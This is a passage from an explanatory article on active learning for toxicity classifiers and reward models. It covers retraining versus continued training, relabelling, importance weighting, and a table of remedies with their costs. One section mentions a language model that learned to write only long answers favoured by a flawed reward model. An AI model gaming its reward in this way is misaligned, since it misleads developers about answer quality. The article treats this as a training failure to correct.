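Later studies found that the best remedy depends on the setting. In *Recovering Plasticity of Neural Networks via Soft Weight Rescaling* (2025), shrink and perturb worked well in a large network but helped small ones only slightly. *On the Occurence of Critical Learning Periods in Neural Networks* (2025) reports that resetting the learning rate, the size of each training step, almost closed the gap. Ash and Adams had also found that other training settings could close it, but training then took as long as starting from scratch. *Do Neural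 Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (2026) reports that networks have less trouble adapting when their data changes gradually, but adding a large batch of previously missing examples is closer to an abrupt change.

For text classifiers, the best recent evidence is more reassuring. In *Train Smarter, Not Harder*, Omar, Rozenshtein and colleagues (2026) ran active learning with three pretrained language models on six tasks, including toxicity detection, going from 200 labels to 1,000 in each run. Continuing to train the same model as labels were added gave nearly the same final F1 as starting over each time, and was 33% to 41% faster.

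But the models that continued were more often confidently wrong, scoring 44% to 47% worse on a measure that penalises confident mistakes. That could help a blind spot persist, because uncertainty sampling skips items the model is confident about. Omar and colleagues treat this as a reason to retrain early rather than a proven effect, and they didn't measure recall on missing groups.

Their method retrains the model from scratch until it seems stable, and from then on only continues training the existing model. One version judges stability by accuracy on a fixed set of labelled examples. This version reduced training time by 15% to 32% and avoided about half of the loss from overconfidence. But accuracy could also level off because the classifier has learned everything except a rare group. If labellers found that group after the switch, the method could not go back to retraining from scratch,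 a limitation that Omar and colleagues acknowledge.

A small classifier gives little reason to risk avoiding retraining. A full run with retraining took between 14 and 27 minutes on average, depending on the model, while 1,000 labels would cost the forum $500. The saving matters much more for a reward model with billions of weights. The Latin project takes a middle course. In every round, it discards what the model learned from earlier human labels by returning to the version trained only on synthetic examples, then trains that version on the old and new human labels together.

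### Correcting old labels and comparisons

Retraining removes the influence of old weights but not of old labels. If labellers marked comments containing coded insults as harmless, adding more randomly sampled comments will only dilute the mistake. People have to label the original comments again, without seeing the old answer, so that it doesn't anchor them.

When labels have importance weights, it makes sense to recheck those with the largest weights first. A mistake with a weight of 50 does as much damage as 50 mistakes with a weight of 1, but correcting it costs 50 cents, the same as correcting just one of them. Relabelling can't help a model recognise coded insults if the labelled set contains none.

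For reward models, the equivalent of collecting new labels is comparing the trained language model's current responses. Fresh comparisons brought Wolf and colleagues' reward models closer to the larger reward model used as a judge. But if a language model has learned to write only long answers, people never get short ones to compare, and no weighting of the comparisons can correct for that.

Developers could keep some variety by taking a small share of answers from an earlier version of the model, or by asking the current one for short answers. In the example with length and accuracy, people would then compare some short accurate answers with long inaccurate ones, the pairs on which the reward model is most clearly wrong. The added answers may be worse than the current model's best, so some comparisons will provide little information about the responses users see. Developers should also restart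 the language model from its original weights, since Wolf and colleagues found that the language model could stay bad after its reward model had improved.

### Which remedy for which failure

The costs below again assume 50 cents a label.

| Failure | Remedy | Cost | When it doesn't work |
|---|---|---|---|
| There are too few target cases to train a first model | Several different searches, or synthetic examples | Time to write searches or examples | Nobody thinks of the missing kind |
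| The model confidently rejects a group that nobody knows about | A minimum chance of selection for every comment | $1,000 per 100,000 comments for a 2% chance | The group is very small |
| The missing group forms a cluster of its own | Hierarchical sampling | Clustering, plus some labels for every cluster | The group is scattered among harmless comments |
| The missing group shares words with known cases | Constrained sampling | Almost nothing | There are very few labelled target cases |
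| A simple model gives too little weight to a group that people rarely label | Importance weighting | Noisier training | Some items have no chance of selection |
| Old weights make the model overconfident | Retraining from scratch | Minutes for a small classifier, far more for a large model | The labels themselves are wrong or incomplete |
| People labelled a kind of case wrongly | Relabelling | $0.50 for each label checked | No examples of that kind are in the set |
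| A reward model has seen only one style of answer | Fresh comparisons that include other styles | New comparisons, some of weaker answers | Labellers prefer the wrong style themselves |

Random sampling is the best choice when nobody knows what is missing and the missing group isn't too rare. If coded insults make up 0.5% of comments, the forum pays about $100 for each one it finds, and the same labels can reveal other gaps. Random sampling is also a good choice when the model's scores are too poor to guide the search. In Silcock and Löwe's experiments, it did better than uncertainty sampling on the omitted religions but worse on the news task, where the scores were more reliable.

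Researchers who use a classifier to measure something, such as how much hate each religion attracts, have a further reason to pay for labels on randomly chosen documents. Silcock and Löwe point out that statistical methods can correct such measurements for the classifier's errors, but only if every document had a known, nonzero chance of being labeled. Choosing documents by keyword search doesn't meet that condition.

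Random sampling becomes too expensive for collecting training examples of much rarer groups. If 200 of every million comments were coded insults, each one would cost about $2,500 to find. At that price, a random sample can at best show that the group exists, and people would have to search for more examples or write them.
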